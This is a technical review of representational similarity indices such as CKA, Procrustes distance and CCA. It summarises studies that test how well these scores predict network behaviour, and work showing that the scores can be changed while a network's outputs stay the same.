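A similarity score can reveal little about behaviour even when chance similarity and outliers haven't distorted it. People usually compute an index to learn whether two networks behave alike, so several groups have checked the indices against direct measurements of behaviour. The indices track large differences, such as those between early and late layers, fairly well. They do much worse with networks that share an architecture and training data and differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

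### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding and colleagues treat an index like a medical test for whether two representations differ in important ways. A good index is sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific enough to ignore changes that don't. Invariance to reordering the units is a simple kind of specificity, but specificity also covers changes that no formula describes, such as retraining from a different seed.

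To score an index, they proceed as follows:

1. Collect a set of representations that differ in some respect, such as the layer or the seed.
2. Measure what each one can do as a single number, f. This is either the accuracy of a linear probe or the whole network's accuracy on inputs unlike its training data (out-of-distribution accuracy).
3. Take the representation with the highest f as the reference, A.
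4. For every other representation B, compute the difference in function, |f(A) − f(B)|, and the distance between A and B according to the index.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists. Spearman's ρ is 1 if both put the representations in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

The reference has to be the best-performing network because two poor networks can have the same accuracy but make quite different mistakes. Even a good index should have a ρ well below 1, since f measures one ability and the index responds to every kind of difference.

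### The seed test

Ding and colleagues began with two simpler tests. In the first, they assumed that networks differing only in their random seed are essentially the same, because their predictions on ordinary inputs are highly correlated. Layer 7 of one network should therefore score as closer to layer 7 of another than to distant layers of its own network.

In the earlier comparison of BERT models, CKA and Procrustes passed and PWCCA failed. BERT is a language model that learns to fill in missing words. Ding and colleagues used the base version, which has 12 layers of 768 units. They suggest that a new seed mostly changes the weak directions, which layers of the same network tend to share, and that CCA-based indices give these directions too much weight.

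The assumption behind the seed test turned out to be partly wrong. Ding and colleagues also examined 100 copies of BERT with the same pretrained weights, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the fine-tuning seed and did about equally well on ordinary examples. But their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on HANS, a set of trick examples in which the second sentence reuses the words of the first but doesn't follow from it. An index that ignored the seed would miss this difference. PWCCA, which had failed the seed test, tracked it best, with a ρ of 0.57, compared with 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA.

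The distances in this experiment came from ordinary examples, not from HANS. They still gave some indication of how the models would behave on unusual inputs, which a comparison of ordinary test accuracies could not have done.

### Deleting components from BERT

The second simple test concerns sensitivity. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT base, starting with the weakest. After each deletion, they trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative film reviews in the SST-2 dataset, and measured the distance between the reduced layer and the original. They counted the change as detected once this distance exceeded the average distance between networks with different seeds.

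With all components present, the probe was 80% accurate, and guessing would give 50%.

| Index | Components deleted before the index detected the change | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect a change until only about 23 of the 768 components remained. By then, the probe had lost more than half of its accuracy above chance.

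CKA detected the change later than Procrustes because it gives weak directions even less weight. A layer and its reduced copy share all the directions that remain, so the two formulas simplify to

CKA = √(share of Σλᵢ² that remains)

s = √(share of Σλᵢ that remains),

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th component and s is the overlap used to compute Procrustes distance. If the variances fell in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the top 23 of 768 components would have 52% of the variance but 97% of the sum of squares. Deleting all the others would leave CKA at 0.99, while the squared Procrustes distance would be 0.56.

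The percentages in the table depend on the baseline as well as on each index's sensitivity, because an index that finds large differences between seeds needs a larger change to exceed them. This BERT wasn't fine-tuned to recognise sentiment, so it may not have used the information that the probe read. Training also doesn't normally remove exactly the weakest components. The experiment is good evidence that CKA has a large blind spot, but it can't show how often CKA misses real differences between networks.

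### Correlations with accuracy

Ding and colleagues then applied the full procedure to sets of BERT base models, smaller BERT medium models, and ResNet-14 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives Spearman's ρ.

| What varies | Measure of function | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe, sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
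| BERT: seed and deleted components | Probe, sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-14: seed and layer | Probe, 100 kinds of object | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
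| ResNet-14: seed and layer | Probe, house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| ResNet-14: seed | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

Averaged over the language tests, the three indices are almost equal, at 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. Procrustes is the most consistent because it is always close to the best index, while CKA falls behind when components are deleted and PWCCA falls behind when layers vary. PWCCA has no values for ResNet-14 because the layers had more units than there were images.

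How well the scores track what networks do depends much more on what varies between the models than on the choice of index. The correlations near 0.9 come from sets that include every layer of BERT. Probe accuracy changes a lot with depth and little with the seed, so an index that measured only a layer's depth would also correlate highly. When only the seeds vary, the correlations are moderate on HANS, weak on antonyms and close to zero on numerical reasoning and corrupted images.

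Ding and colleagues offer the antonym, numerical and corrupted-image tests as a challenge for future indices. They suggest that scores were low on the language tests because the models' accuracies differed less than on HANS, which left less to predict, and because varying the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds together may make the task harder for an index. Both explanations are plausible, but most people who compare two networks of the same kind will face the same difficulties.

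### ReSi: 24 indices on six tests

Testing three indices on a handful of models isn't enough to decide which index to use. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger benchmark, with 24 indices, 14 architectures and seven datasets. It covers image classifiers, language models and graph neural networks, which classify nodes in a graph, such as papers linked by citations. All the representations come from the last hidden layer, except in the test that compares layers.

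Two of the six tests compare similarity scores with the models' predictions. The researchers trained ten models that differed only in their random seed. In the first test, they checked whether pairs with less similar representations also differed more in accuracy. In the second, they checked whether those pairs differed more in their outputs on individual inputs.

Three further tests use groups of five models trained under different conditions, and require the index to give higher scores within groups than between them:

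- **Randomised labels:** Some groups learned from correct labels, others from labels that were partly or wholly random and that they had to memorise.
- **Shortcuts:** The training data contained an artificial clue to the correct answer, which was more reliable for some groups than for others.
- **Augmentation:** The groups saw different amounts of altered training data, which teaches a model to ignore such alterations.

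The sixth test checks whether layers of one network become less similar the further apart they are.

The next table gives results for BERT on film reviews, followed by ResNet-18 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The two prediction tests and the layer test use Spearman's ρ. The three group tests use the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every pair within a group scores higher than every pair from different groups. With five groups of five models, random scores would give an area of about 0.17. Jaccard similarity is a form of nearest-neighbour overlap that divides the number of neighbours two models share for an input by the number that appear in either model's list.

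| Test (BERT / ResNet-18) | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | SVCCA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.21 | −0.33 / −0.02 | −0.08 / 0.29 | 0.17 / −0.11 |
| Output difference | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.24 | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.47 / 0.21 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Randomised labels | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.36 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
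| Augmentation | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.61 / 0.40 | 0.39 / 0.79 |
| Layer distance | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.64 / 0.20 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

No index led on every test or in every domain. Across all tests, linear CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph networks. Jaccard similarity did best on images, indices based on neighbours did well on graphs, and Procrustes was consistently in the top half. The CCA family generally did worse than indices that align two representations or compare their similarity matrices.

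An index that ranks high overall can still be unreliable. CKA ranks first overall on language models, but it hardly separated BERT models that relied on a shortcut from those that didn't, and its correlation with their differences in accuracy was about zero. On ResNet-18, it separated such groups perfectly. Whether CKA can detect reliance on a shortcut seems to depend on the kind of network, and a user can't tell from the score.

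Preprocessing also affects how well an index performs. ReSi includes Procrustes distance both with and without dividing each representation by its overall size. On BERT models trained with randomised labels, the version that keeps the size scored 0.86 and the other scored 0.49. A simpler index, which only compares how closely each model's activations point in the same direction as their average, scored 0.96. Memorising random labels apparently changes the overall size and spread of BERT's activations, and most indices discard the size.

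*From Layers to Networks* (Khandaita and Gerken, 2026) reports results from the accuracy test for more architectures. The correlation between CKA and differences in accuracy is 0.48 for SmolLM2, a larger language model, but 0.16 for ResNet-101, 0.03 for the image classifier VGG-11 and −0.20 for VGG-19. These correlations are noisy because ten models give only 45 pairs, and each model appears in nine of them. Models trained alike probably also differ little in accuracy. Still, nothing here suggests that the difference in accuracy between two VGG networks could be inferred from their CKA.

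Khandaita and Gerken get better results by using several layers at once. They turn each layer's table of similarities into the transition probabilities of a random walk between inputs, multiply these tables across several layers, and compute CKA on the product. Two inputs get a high value only if a chain of similar inputs connects them through the successive layers. With this method, the correlation with accuracy differences rose to 0.43 for BERT and 0.58 for SmolLM2. It also rose on two of Ding and colleagues' challenge tests, to 0.41 on antonyms and 0.20 on numerical reasoning (these are the Spearman values; Khandaita and Gerken's table appears to have the headings for its two rank correlations swapped). Using layers from the whole network worked best for predicting accuracy, while using only the deepest layers worked best for predicting outputs. The single-layer indices did not have this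 extra choice of which layers to combine, and even with it the correlations on the challenge tests are modest.

### High scores between networks that work differently

Correlations average over many pairs. Individual cases show how an index can give a high score to networks that clearly differ in function.

Davari and colleagues compared three versions of an image classifier: one trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained to memorise the same images with random labels, and one left untrained with random weights. In the early layers, CKA between the normal network and each of the other two was fairly high. But the filters in those layers, the small patterns of weights applied to each patch of an image, looked completely different in the three networks.

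The appearance of the filters is weak evidence by itself, because early layers inherit the similarities between the images whatever their filters look like. This is also the most likely reason for the high CKA scores. Linear probes are a better check, and they too indicated that the early layers were not equally useful. In ReSi, however, CKA at the final layer perfectly separated ResNet-18 models trained on correct labels from those trained on random ones. A high CKA score between early layers is therefore much weaker evidence of shared learning than the same score near the output.

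Another case involves networks that had all learned the same task well. Adversarial training uses images slightly altered to make a network fail, so that the network becomes robust to such alterations. In 2022, Haydn Jones and colleagues proposed, based partly on high CKA scores between robust networks, that these networks become highly similar whatever their architecture. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested this in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* by also comparing the networks' predictions.

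On ImageNet, representations became more similar as robustness increased, according to CKA and three other indices, but robust networks agreed with each other on the class of an ordinary image less often than standard networks did. Robust networks are also less accurate, which leaves more room for disagreement, but they agreed much less than their accuracies allowed.

Results from Klabunde and colleagues don't support the obvious explanation, that the representations differ only on the images where the predictions differ. They split the images by whether the two networks agreed and computed the indices on each set. CKA, Procrustes and an index of topological similarity were all higher on the images where the networks disagreed. Jaccard similarity was lower there, but by the equivalent of less than one neighbour in ten. The two sets contain different images, and perhaps different numbers of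 them, so some of the gap may come from the sampling effects that change any score. But there is no sign that the indices could have identified the images on which the networks would disagree.

They traced the difference to the last step, the linear classifier that turns the final representation into a class. They discarded each robust network's classifier and trained a new one on the same representations. The new classifiers were less accurate, which would normally reduce agreement, yet most pairs of networks agreed more often than they had with their original classifiers. The representations therefore contained enough shared information for similar predictions, but the original classifiers had used it differently.

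The high similarity was less general than hypothesized. Similarity rose with robustness on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only Jaccard similarity showed a significant trend on ordinary images.

### An average over possible readouts

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* helps explain these results by proving that CKA measures how well two representations agree on average over many possible tasks. A task is a target z that assigns one value to each of the n inputs, for example +1 to every picture of an animal and −1 to the others. A linear readout approximates the target with a weighted sum of the units' activations.

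1. Choose the readout weights w for network X that make zᵀXw/n − (b/2)‖w‖² as large as possible. The first term rewards agreement with the target, and the second penalises large weights, with b setting the strength of the penalty.
2. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = Xᵀz/(nb).
3. The readout's output is then Xw = XXᵀz/(nb), which is the Gram matrix multiplied by the target.
4. For network Y, the output is YYᵀz/(nb). Multiplying the two outputs input by input and adding up gives a number proportional to zᵀXXᵀYYᵀz.
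5. Average this over random targets whose n values are uncorrelated and have the same variance. The result is proportional to the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two Gram matrices, which is CKA's numerator.

Dividing this average by the corresponding averages for each network compared with itself gives linear CKA. If the penalty applies to the size of the output instead of the weights, the same steps give mean squared CCA. Xiong and colleagues use the distance version of this result, in which the squared centered kernel distance equals the average squared difference between the two outputs.

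A trained classifier has one readout per class, fitted to a particular task, and its prediction depends only on which output is largest. The proof is about an average over random targets, so two networks can agree on most possible targets and still disagree on the task they were trained for. The proof also doesn't guarantee that each network's own classifier is the best readout for its representation. For example, new classifiers for the robust ImageNet networks agreed more than the ones the networks had learned.

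The average also depends more on targets that follow strong directions, because the penalty on large weights gives them larger outputs than targets that follow weak directions. In the earlier 16-image example, removing three of the four image properties left the readout for animals unchanged and reduced the readout for colour to zero. CKA stayed at 0.988 because the output for animals had been about 11 times as large as the output for colour. A real network can put large weights on a weak direction, and BERT's sentiment probe probably did something similar.

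Procrustes distance is a stricter measure, which bounds the average difference between readouts. Similar readouts guarantee a small Procrustes distance only when the difference between the two Gram matrices is concentrated in a few directions. Because the bound applies only to the average, a small Procrustes distance between robust networks doesn't mean that their predictions agree. Predicting one network's activations from another's by linear regression has a similar weakness. In simulations by Braun and colleagues, prediction quality depended mainly on which type of solution each linear network had reached, rather than on whether the two computed the same function.

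The averaging is unnecessary when only one task matters. With the target z fixed, the two outputs are XXᵀz and YYᵀz, and the cosine between them measures how closely the two readouts agree on that task. The paper that gives the proof suggests using a fixed target for comparisons that test a specific hypothesis. It also considers the worst possible target, but this is less useful because centred activations can't reproduce a target that is the same for every input. The worst-case overlap is therefore never above zero, even for two identical networks.

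### Is accuracy the right standard?

One objection to these tests is that they define function narrowly. Two classifiers with 90% accuracy can disagree on up to 20% of inputs, because each may be wrong where the other is right. A test based on accuracy still treats them as the same and penalizes an index that scores them as different. ReSi's second test avoids this problem by comparing outputs input by input. For BERT, the correlation with CKA rises from −0.06 on the accuracy test to 0.48 on the output test, so some of CKA's apparent failure came from the accuracy test. But for ResNet-18, CKA's correlation falls slightly, from 0.36 to 0.30, and PWCCA does equally badly on both tests for BERT.

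Klabunde, Wald and colleagues accept a broader version of this objection. Networks can differ in accuracy, robustness, reliance on texture or shape, and training data, among other things, so there is no single correct answer for an index to reproduce. A researcher may also study the geometry for its own sake. The group's own tests assume that models trained in different ways have different representations, although nobody can fully control what a model learns.

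Some evidence suggests that layers with the highest similarity scores also function similarly. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. For each pair, it measured how well a rotation or another linear map could reproduce one layer's activations from the other's, and how much accuracy the second network kept when it received the first network's activations through a small trained connecting layer. As the reproduction became nearly perfect, the probability of keeping more than 95% of the accuracy approached 1. Many pairs with low similarity also kept their accuracy, so dissimilar representations can support the same task.

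This result gives only limited support to CKA, because nearly perfect reproduction is a much stricter condition than a CKA near 1. In the calculation for BERT-sized layers, deleting 745 of 768 components left CKA at 0.99, but no rotation of the reduced layer could account for more than 52% of the original variance. All the pairs also came from image classifiers that were either both convolutional or both fully connected. As with any stitching test, the two networks may still give different answers on their own.

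The same experiments show that functional similarity depends on the task. When the researchers grouped CIFAR-100's 100 classes into 20 broader categories, without changing the representations, pairs of layers almost always became at least as similar in function. Two networks may be interchangeable for telling fish from trees but quite different for telling a shark from a ray. A claim of functional similarity should therefore specify the task, just as a similarity score should be reported with the inputs used to compute it.

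Accuracy measures only a narrow part of what a network does, which is a good reason not to dismiss an index for failing to predict small accuracy differences between seeds. But that doesn't account for the other results. BERT's reduced layer had lost information that a simple probe could previously read, and the comparison of robust networks used individual predictions instead of overall accuracy. Someone who reports a high CKA as evidence that two networks behave alike is making a claim about function, so it is reasonable to test that claim with whichever functions matter to them.

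Replacing the indices with a few functional tests would also have a drawback, because a small set of probes can miss differences that nobody thought to test for, as Ding and colleagues point out. For example, the BERT models did equally well on ordinary sentences but very differently on HANS, and a distance between their representations partly indicated this difference.

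## Changing a score without changing behaviour

A similarity score can change a lot while a network's outputs stay exactly the same. One reason is that some changes to a layer's activations have no effect on the next layer. For example, a readout that maps 512 units to ten class scores is unaffected by changes along at least 502 directions. The other reason is that many settings of the weights compute the same function, because the next layer can undo a rescaling or mixing of the units, as it did for network C.

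### One function, several scores

A small linear network shows how much a similarity score can change because of directions that the readout doesn't use. Its inputs are eight images, one for each combination of animal or vehicle, red or blue, and large or small, with each property coded as +1 or −1. The network must output +1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. Its hidden layer has two units. The first copies the animal-or-vehicle value and has a readout weight of 1. The second has a readout weight of 0, so it has no effect on the output.

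| | Network D | Network E | Network F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second unit | colour, ±1 | colour, ±3 | size, ±3 |
| Output for animals, vehicles | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| CKA with D | 1 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Squared Procrustes distance from D | 0 | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Mean CCA with D | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The sums of squares for the two units are 8 and 8 in D, and 8 and 72 in both E and F. D and E share both patterns, so their CKA is (8 × 8 + 8 × 72) / √((8² + 8²)(8² + 72²)) = 640/820 ≈ 0.78. D and F share only the animal pattern, so their CKA is 64/820 ≈ 0.08. All three networks give the same output for every possible input, not just these eight.

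Directions that don't affect the output can also raise a score. Suppose network G outputs size instead of animal, and its second unit encodes colour as ±3, as in E. The outputs of E and G are uncorrelated, but the CKA between their hidden layers is 72² / (8² + 72²) ≈ 0.99.

### Which optimal networks have a free representation

Braun and colleagues worked out exactly how much the weights of a linear network with one hidden layer can vary while the training error stays at its minimum. If Z holds the training inputs, one per row, the hidden representation is ZW₁ and the outputs are ZW₁W₂. The training error depends only on the product W₁W₂, so many pairs of weight matrices reach the lowest possible error. Braun and colleagues describe four classes of these optimal solutions, some of which overlap.

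| Class | Quantity it minimises, besides the training error | Gram matrix of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | None | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares solutions | ‖W₁W₂‖² (size of the whole map) | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | ‖ZW₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² (hidden activations plus readout weights) | Unique, reflects the targets |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² (all weights) | Unique, reflects the inputs and the targets |

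In the general and least-squares classes, the hidden layer only has to keep enough information for the readout to produce the right outputs. Braun and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which a network learns where 16 items belong in a hierarchy of categories. They found an optimal network whose hidden activations for the 16 items trace the outline of an elephant. They call such representations task-agnostic, because the Gram matrix depends on which of the many optimal sets of weights the network has.

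The two minimum-norm classes have task-specific representations, which the training data determine up to a rotation or reflection. If the outputs must contain a pattern across the inputs with singular value s, and the hidden layer carries that pattern with singular value h, the readout has to multiply it by s/h. In the minimum representation-norm class, the pattern adds h² + s²/h² to the quantity being minimised, and this sum is smallest when h² = s. Any other activity in the hidden layer would increase that quantity without improving the output, so the optimal network has none. This fixes every eigenvalue and eigenvector of the Gram matrix, so any two networks of this class have a CKA of 1.

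When Braun and colleagues let networks wander at random among the least-squares solutions, the correlation between two networks' tables of distances between inputs fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. The correlation stayed constant within each minimum-norm class. Networks from the two different minimum-norm classes scored below perfect similarity even when they computed the same function, because each class has its own Gram matrix. A representational score therefore reflects function reliably only if both networks are known to have the same kind of solution.

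### Why noise in the weights matters

If so many representations work, it is odd that separately trained networks so often have similar ones. Braun and colleagues looked for an advantage that would favour task-specific representations, and ruled out two candidates. Good performance on a second dataset doesn't require them. Nor does robustness to noise in the inputs, because the expected loss under such noise is

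constant + (σ²/2) · ‖W₁W₂‖².

This depends only on the product of the two weight matrices. It selects the least-squares solutions, whose hidden layers are almost unconstrained.

When the noise is in the weights themselves, only minimum representation-norm solutions are optimal. Errors in the readout weights are multiplied by the hidden activations, so large activations increase their effect. Errors in the input weights disturb the hidden layer, and large readout weights amplify the disturbance. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss grows with ‖ZW₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², which is the quantity that these solutions minimise.

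In example networks D, E and F, independent noise of variance σ² in the three input properties gives an expected squared output error of σ². Small noise of the same variance in every weight gives an error of about 5σ² in D but about 13σ² in E and F. The error is larger in E and F because the unit that their readout normally ignores has larger activations, and noise in the readout weights lets some of that activation reach the output.

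Braun and colleagues suggest that networks may come to share representations because training favours this kind of robustness, for example through penalties that keep weights small. Weight decay, a standard penalty on the sum of squared weights, pushes networks towards the minimum weight-norm class. Ordinarily trained networks can therefore still have high similarity scores despite the dissociation, but those scores depend on how training selects among solutions as well as on the task.

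These proofs cover linear networks, but experiments with a nonlinear one gave similar results. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST handwritten digits, then changed its weights until its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class stayed the same for every training image.

The experiments also included changes that preserve the outputs exactly, such as adding units with random incoming weights and no outgoing ones. None of these changes increased the test error by itself. When noise was added to the weights, however, networks with rescaled, added or duplicated units degraded faster than the original. Those with duplicated units degraded least because the duplicates' errors partly average out.

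### Rescaling units in large networks

In networks with the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative values with zero, one can multiply a unit's activations by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's function. *Contravariance Theory* proves that CKA between two networks with exactly the same function can be arbitrarily close to zero, and this rescaling is enough to produce such a pair. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units of equal variance, and we multiply the first unit's activations by α in one copy of the network and the second unit's by α in another. The CKA between the copies is 2α²/(1 + α⁴), or 0.02 for α = 10, although the next layer uses both units in each copy.

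Random rescaling changes the scores much less. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) multiplied the units of three image classifiers by random factors between 0 and 2 and adjusted the following weights to compensate. He did this 50 times for each classifier and compared the last hidden layer before and after on 25,000 images. The table gives the range of the averages for the three classifiers.

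| Index | Original and rescaled copy |
|---|---|
| Debiased CKA | 0.90–0.94 |
| Bures similarity (the Procrustes overlap s) | 0.92–0.96 |
| Distance correlation | 0.91–0.97 |
| Rank correlation of distances between inputs | 0.84–0.96 |

None of these indices equals 1, the value for identical networks. CCA and PWCCA would equal 1 because they are unaffected by any such rescaling, but Armenta did not include them in the comparison.

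If the units were uncorrelated and equally strong, factors like these would lower CKA to about 0.75. The real scores are higher, probably because each strong direction is spread over many units, so the random factors partly average out. Debiased CKA still ranked the pairs sensibly, with scores of 0.36 to 0.54 between different classifiers and at most 0.06 between a classifier and an untrained copy. An accidental rescaling of this size is therefore unlikely to make two identical networks look unrelated, but a deliberate one can.

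### Training a network towards a chosen CKA map

Davari and colleagues tested deliberate manipulation on trained networks. Their target was the CKA map, a table of the CKA between every two layers of one network, which researchers often use to compare architectures. Starting from a trained classifier, they continued training with the loss

difference from the original outputs + λ · Σ ln cosh(Mᵢⱼ − Tᵢⱼ),

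where M is the network's CKA map and T is the map they wanted. The ln cosh function grows with the gap between the two maps. They adjusted λ as they went, lowering it whenever validation accuracy had fallen too far below the original, and raising it otherwise.

The next table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a small convolutional network and a vision transformer, a transformer that processes images.

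| Network and index | Original | First and last layer made similar | All layers made similar | All layers made dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, linear CKA | 85.9% | 85.4% | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Convolutional, RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 × median | 85.9% | 85.5% | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| Convolutional, RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median | 85.9% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| Vision transformer, CKA | 88.7% | 88.3% | 88.5% | 85.2% |

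Davari and colleagues could raise or lower the convolutional network's linear CKA scores while losing only about half a percentage point of accuracy. They could also make its CKA maps look like a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. Making layers dissimilar reduced accuracy more with RBF CKA and in the transformer, by up to 4.2 points.

They also revisited the block structure of wide networks. They trained versions of ResNet-34 that were two, four and five times the normal width to match the CKA map of the normal-width network. The blocks disappeared, and the maps became nearly identical to the target. Accuracy changed from 93.9% to 93.3% at twice the normal width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times, and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times. The new maps still resembled the target on microscope images of lymph nodes, so they were not specific to the training images.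 A CKA map is thus weak evidence that wide networks need to compute differently from narrow ones.

The loss did not specify how the activations should change. When Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers had all become similar, they saw that part of one class had moved far away from all the other images. A group that is far from the rest in every layer raises the CKA between the layers, just as a shared outlier does. The experiment used the debiased estimator, so debiasing did not prevent this effect.

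Networks with similar accuracy can still behave differently on individual images, and Davari and colleagues did not report how often the two networks made the same prediction. They tested one kind of unfamiliar input, CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Average accuracy on these images was 66.0% before the manipulation and between 65.5% and 66.0% after it.

The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary CKA scores are arbitrary. Normal training has no term that rewards a particular CKA map, and the experiment can't show how often such changes happen without one. An early version of the work was titled *Deceiving the CKA Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, but in the later paper Davari and colleagues write that they do not mean to cast doubt on linear CKA or on the studies that use it. They call for caution mainly when nobody knows or controls how a model was produced,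 as with many downloaded pretrained models. That caution also applies to using a score to test whether one released model derives from another.

### Moving a network away from its own original

A CKA map compares layers within one network. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, lowered the similarity between a network and its own original version. Their method relies on the fact that the outputs of a trained network are very sensitive to a few directions of weight change and barely sensitive to most others. It repeats these steps:

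1. Measure how much the outputs differ from the original ones on a fixed set of inputs, and find the directions in weight space along which this difference grows slowly.
2. Find the weight change that would lower CKA fastest, and remove most of its components along the sensitive directions.
3. Take a small step along what remains.
4. Correct any drift in the outputs with a few steps of ordinary gradient descent.

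When the correction no longer works well enough, the method recomputes the insensitive directions at the current weights.

Huang and colleagues applied this to a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, trained on ImageNet. They adjusted its weights to lower the highest CKA between any layer of the new network and any layer of the original, while matching the original's outputs on 512 photographs of places. The weights changed by only 1.3% of their overall size. The network's first choice of class stayed the same on all 512 photographs, and its ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Yet its CKA with the original was lower than the original's CKA with seven other trained vision models, and even with an untrained transformer.

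The procedure may also have removed some of the similarity that untrained networks inherit from the images themselves, which would make the comparison with the untrained transformer less surprising. In the original network, the pairs of photographs with the most similar activations tended to share content, colours and spatial layout. In the altered network, the most similar pairs still tended to share content and colours, but their layouts were hardly more alike than those of random pairs.

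In small recurrent networks trained on a memory task, random steps along the insensitive directions made a network about as different from its original as a separately trained network would be. Steps chosen to lower CKA made it much more different while changing the weights less. The resulting network solved the task equally well but was worse at recovering its memory after a disturbance to its hidden activations. Huang and colleagues stress that their method preserves the function only approximately and only on the inputs they checked, so the networks may behave differently on other inputs.

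### What counts as the same output

How much a representation can vary also depends on how strictly we hold the outputs fixed. A classifier's last layer computes one number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the classifier is very confident in one class, the other classes have probabilities near zero, and even large changes in their logits barely affect the probabilities.

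*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can have almost the same output probabilities, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, even when no linear map comes close to turning one model's representation into the other's. This also happened in CIFAR-10 classifiers that gave high probability to the same labels.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) shows that matching the logits is a stronger requirement. Suppose two models have identical logits, with last hidden layers X and X′ and readout weights W and W′, so that XW = X′W′. If W has full row rank, which requires at least as many classes as units, then X = X′W′W⁺, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. If W′ also has full row rank, the same argument applies in reverse, so each representation is a linear function of the other.

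Language models normally have more possible next tokens (tens of thousands) than units in their last hidden layer (thousands). If two such models produce identical logits and their output weights read every direction in that layer, the CCA between their last hidden layers must be 1. CKA can still be low, because the linear map between the layers may stretch some directions much more than others. The guarantee about CCA doesn't cover a ten-class image classifier with hundreds of units, or earlier hidden layers.

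### Similarity scores as training targets

Cloos and colleagues optimised the activations directly instead of altering a trained network. As they made random data more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains, they trained decoders on it to see whether it contained the same information about the task as the recordings.

A high similarity score does not guarantee that a dataset encodes task information as well as the neural recordings it is compared with. In one experiment, monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots, and a decoder could tell from the recordings which of the two was relevant. Data optimised to match the recordings under CKA came close to the maximum score, but a decoder identified the relevant feature less accurately from them than from the recordings. The same happened with data optimised for linear regression. A researcher who trains a model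 to match a brain, or another model, by maximising CKA could therefore get an excellent score from a model that lacks the information of interest.

CKA gives extra weight to strong directions. For a representation of many inputs with singular values of 10, 3, 3 and 3, formulas from Cloos and colleagues imply that replacing one weak component with noise of equal variance lowers CKA by only 0.008, while the Procrustes overlap s falls by 0.07. An optimiser that maximises CKA therefore gains almost nothing by matching this component.

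There is also no fixed score, such as a CKA of 0.9, above which the information can be assumed present. Cloos and colleagues measured the score at which decoders could extract 90% of the information they found in the recordings. On a single dataset, this score ranged from under 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the index. For Procrustes, it also varied between datasets, from an overlap s of about 0.71 on one to about 0.95 on another.

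### Whether several indices make manipulation harder

Davari and colleagues recommend using several indices and interpreting each result by the kind of similarity the index measures. This helps diagnose what has changed. In the example above, CKA fell in both E and F, but CCA stayed at 1 for E, which shows that only the strength of a direction had changed. In F, CCA also fell because the second unit carried something else.

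Comparing how well maps of different flexibility fit allows a similar diagnosis. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* examined 12,459 pairs of layers, and an unrestricted linear map always reproduced one layer from the other better than a rotation with rescaling did. If the rotation fits badly and the linear map fits almost perfectly, the next layer could undo the change. In the study's fully connected networks, CKA also agreed closely with the quality of the rotation fit (R² = 0.94), so a large gap between CKA and the rotation fit would be unusual in such networks and worth investigating.

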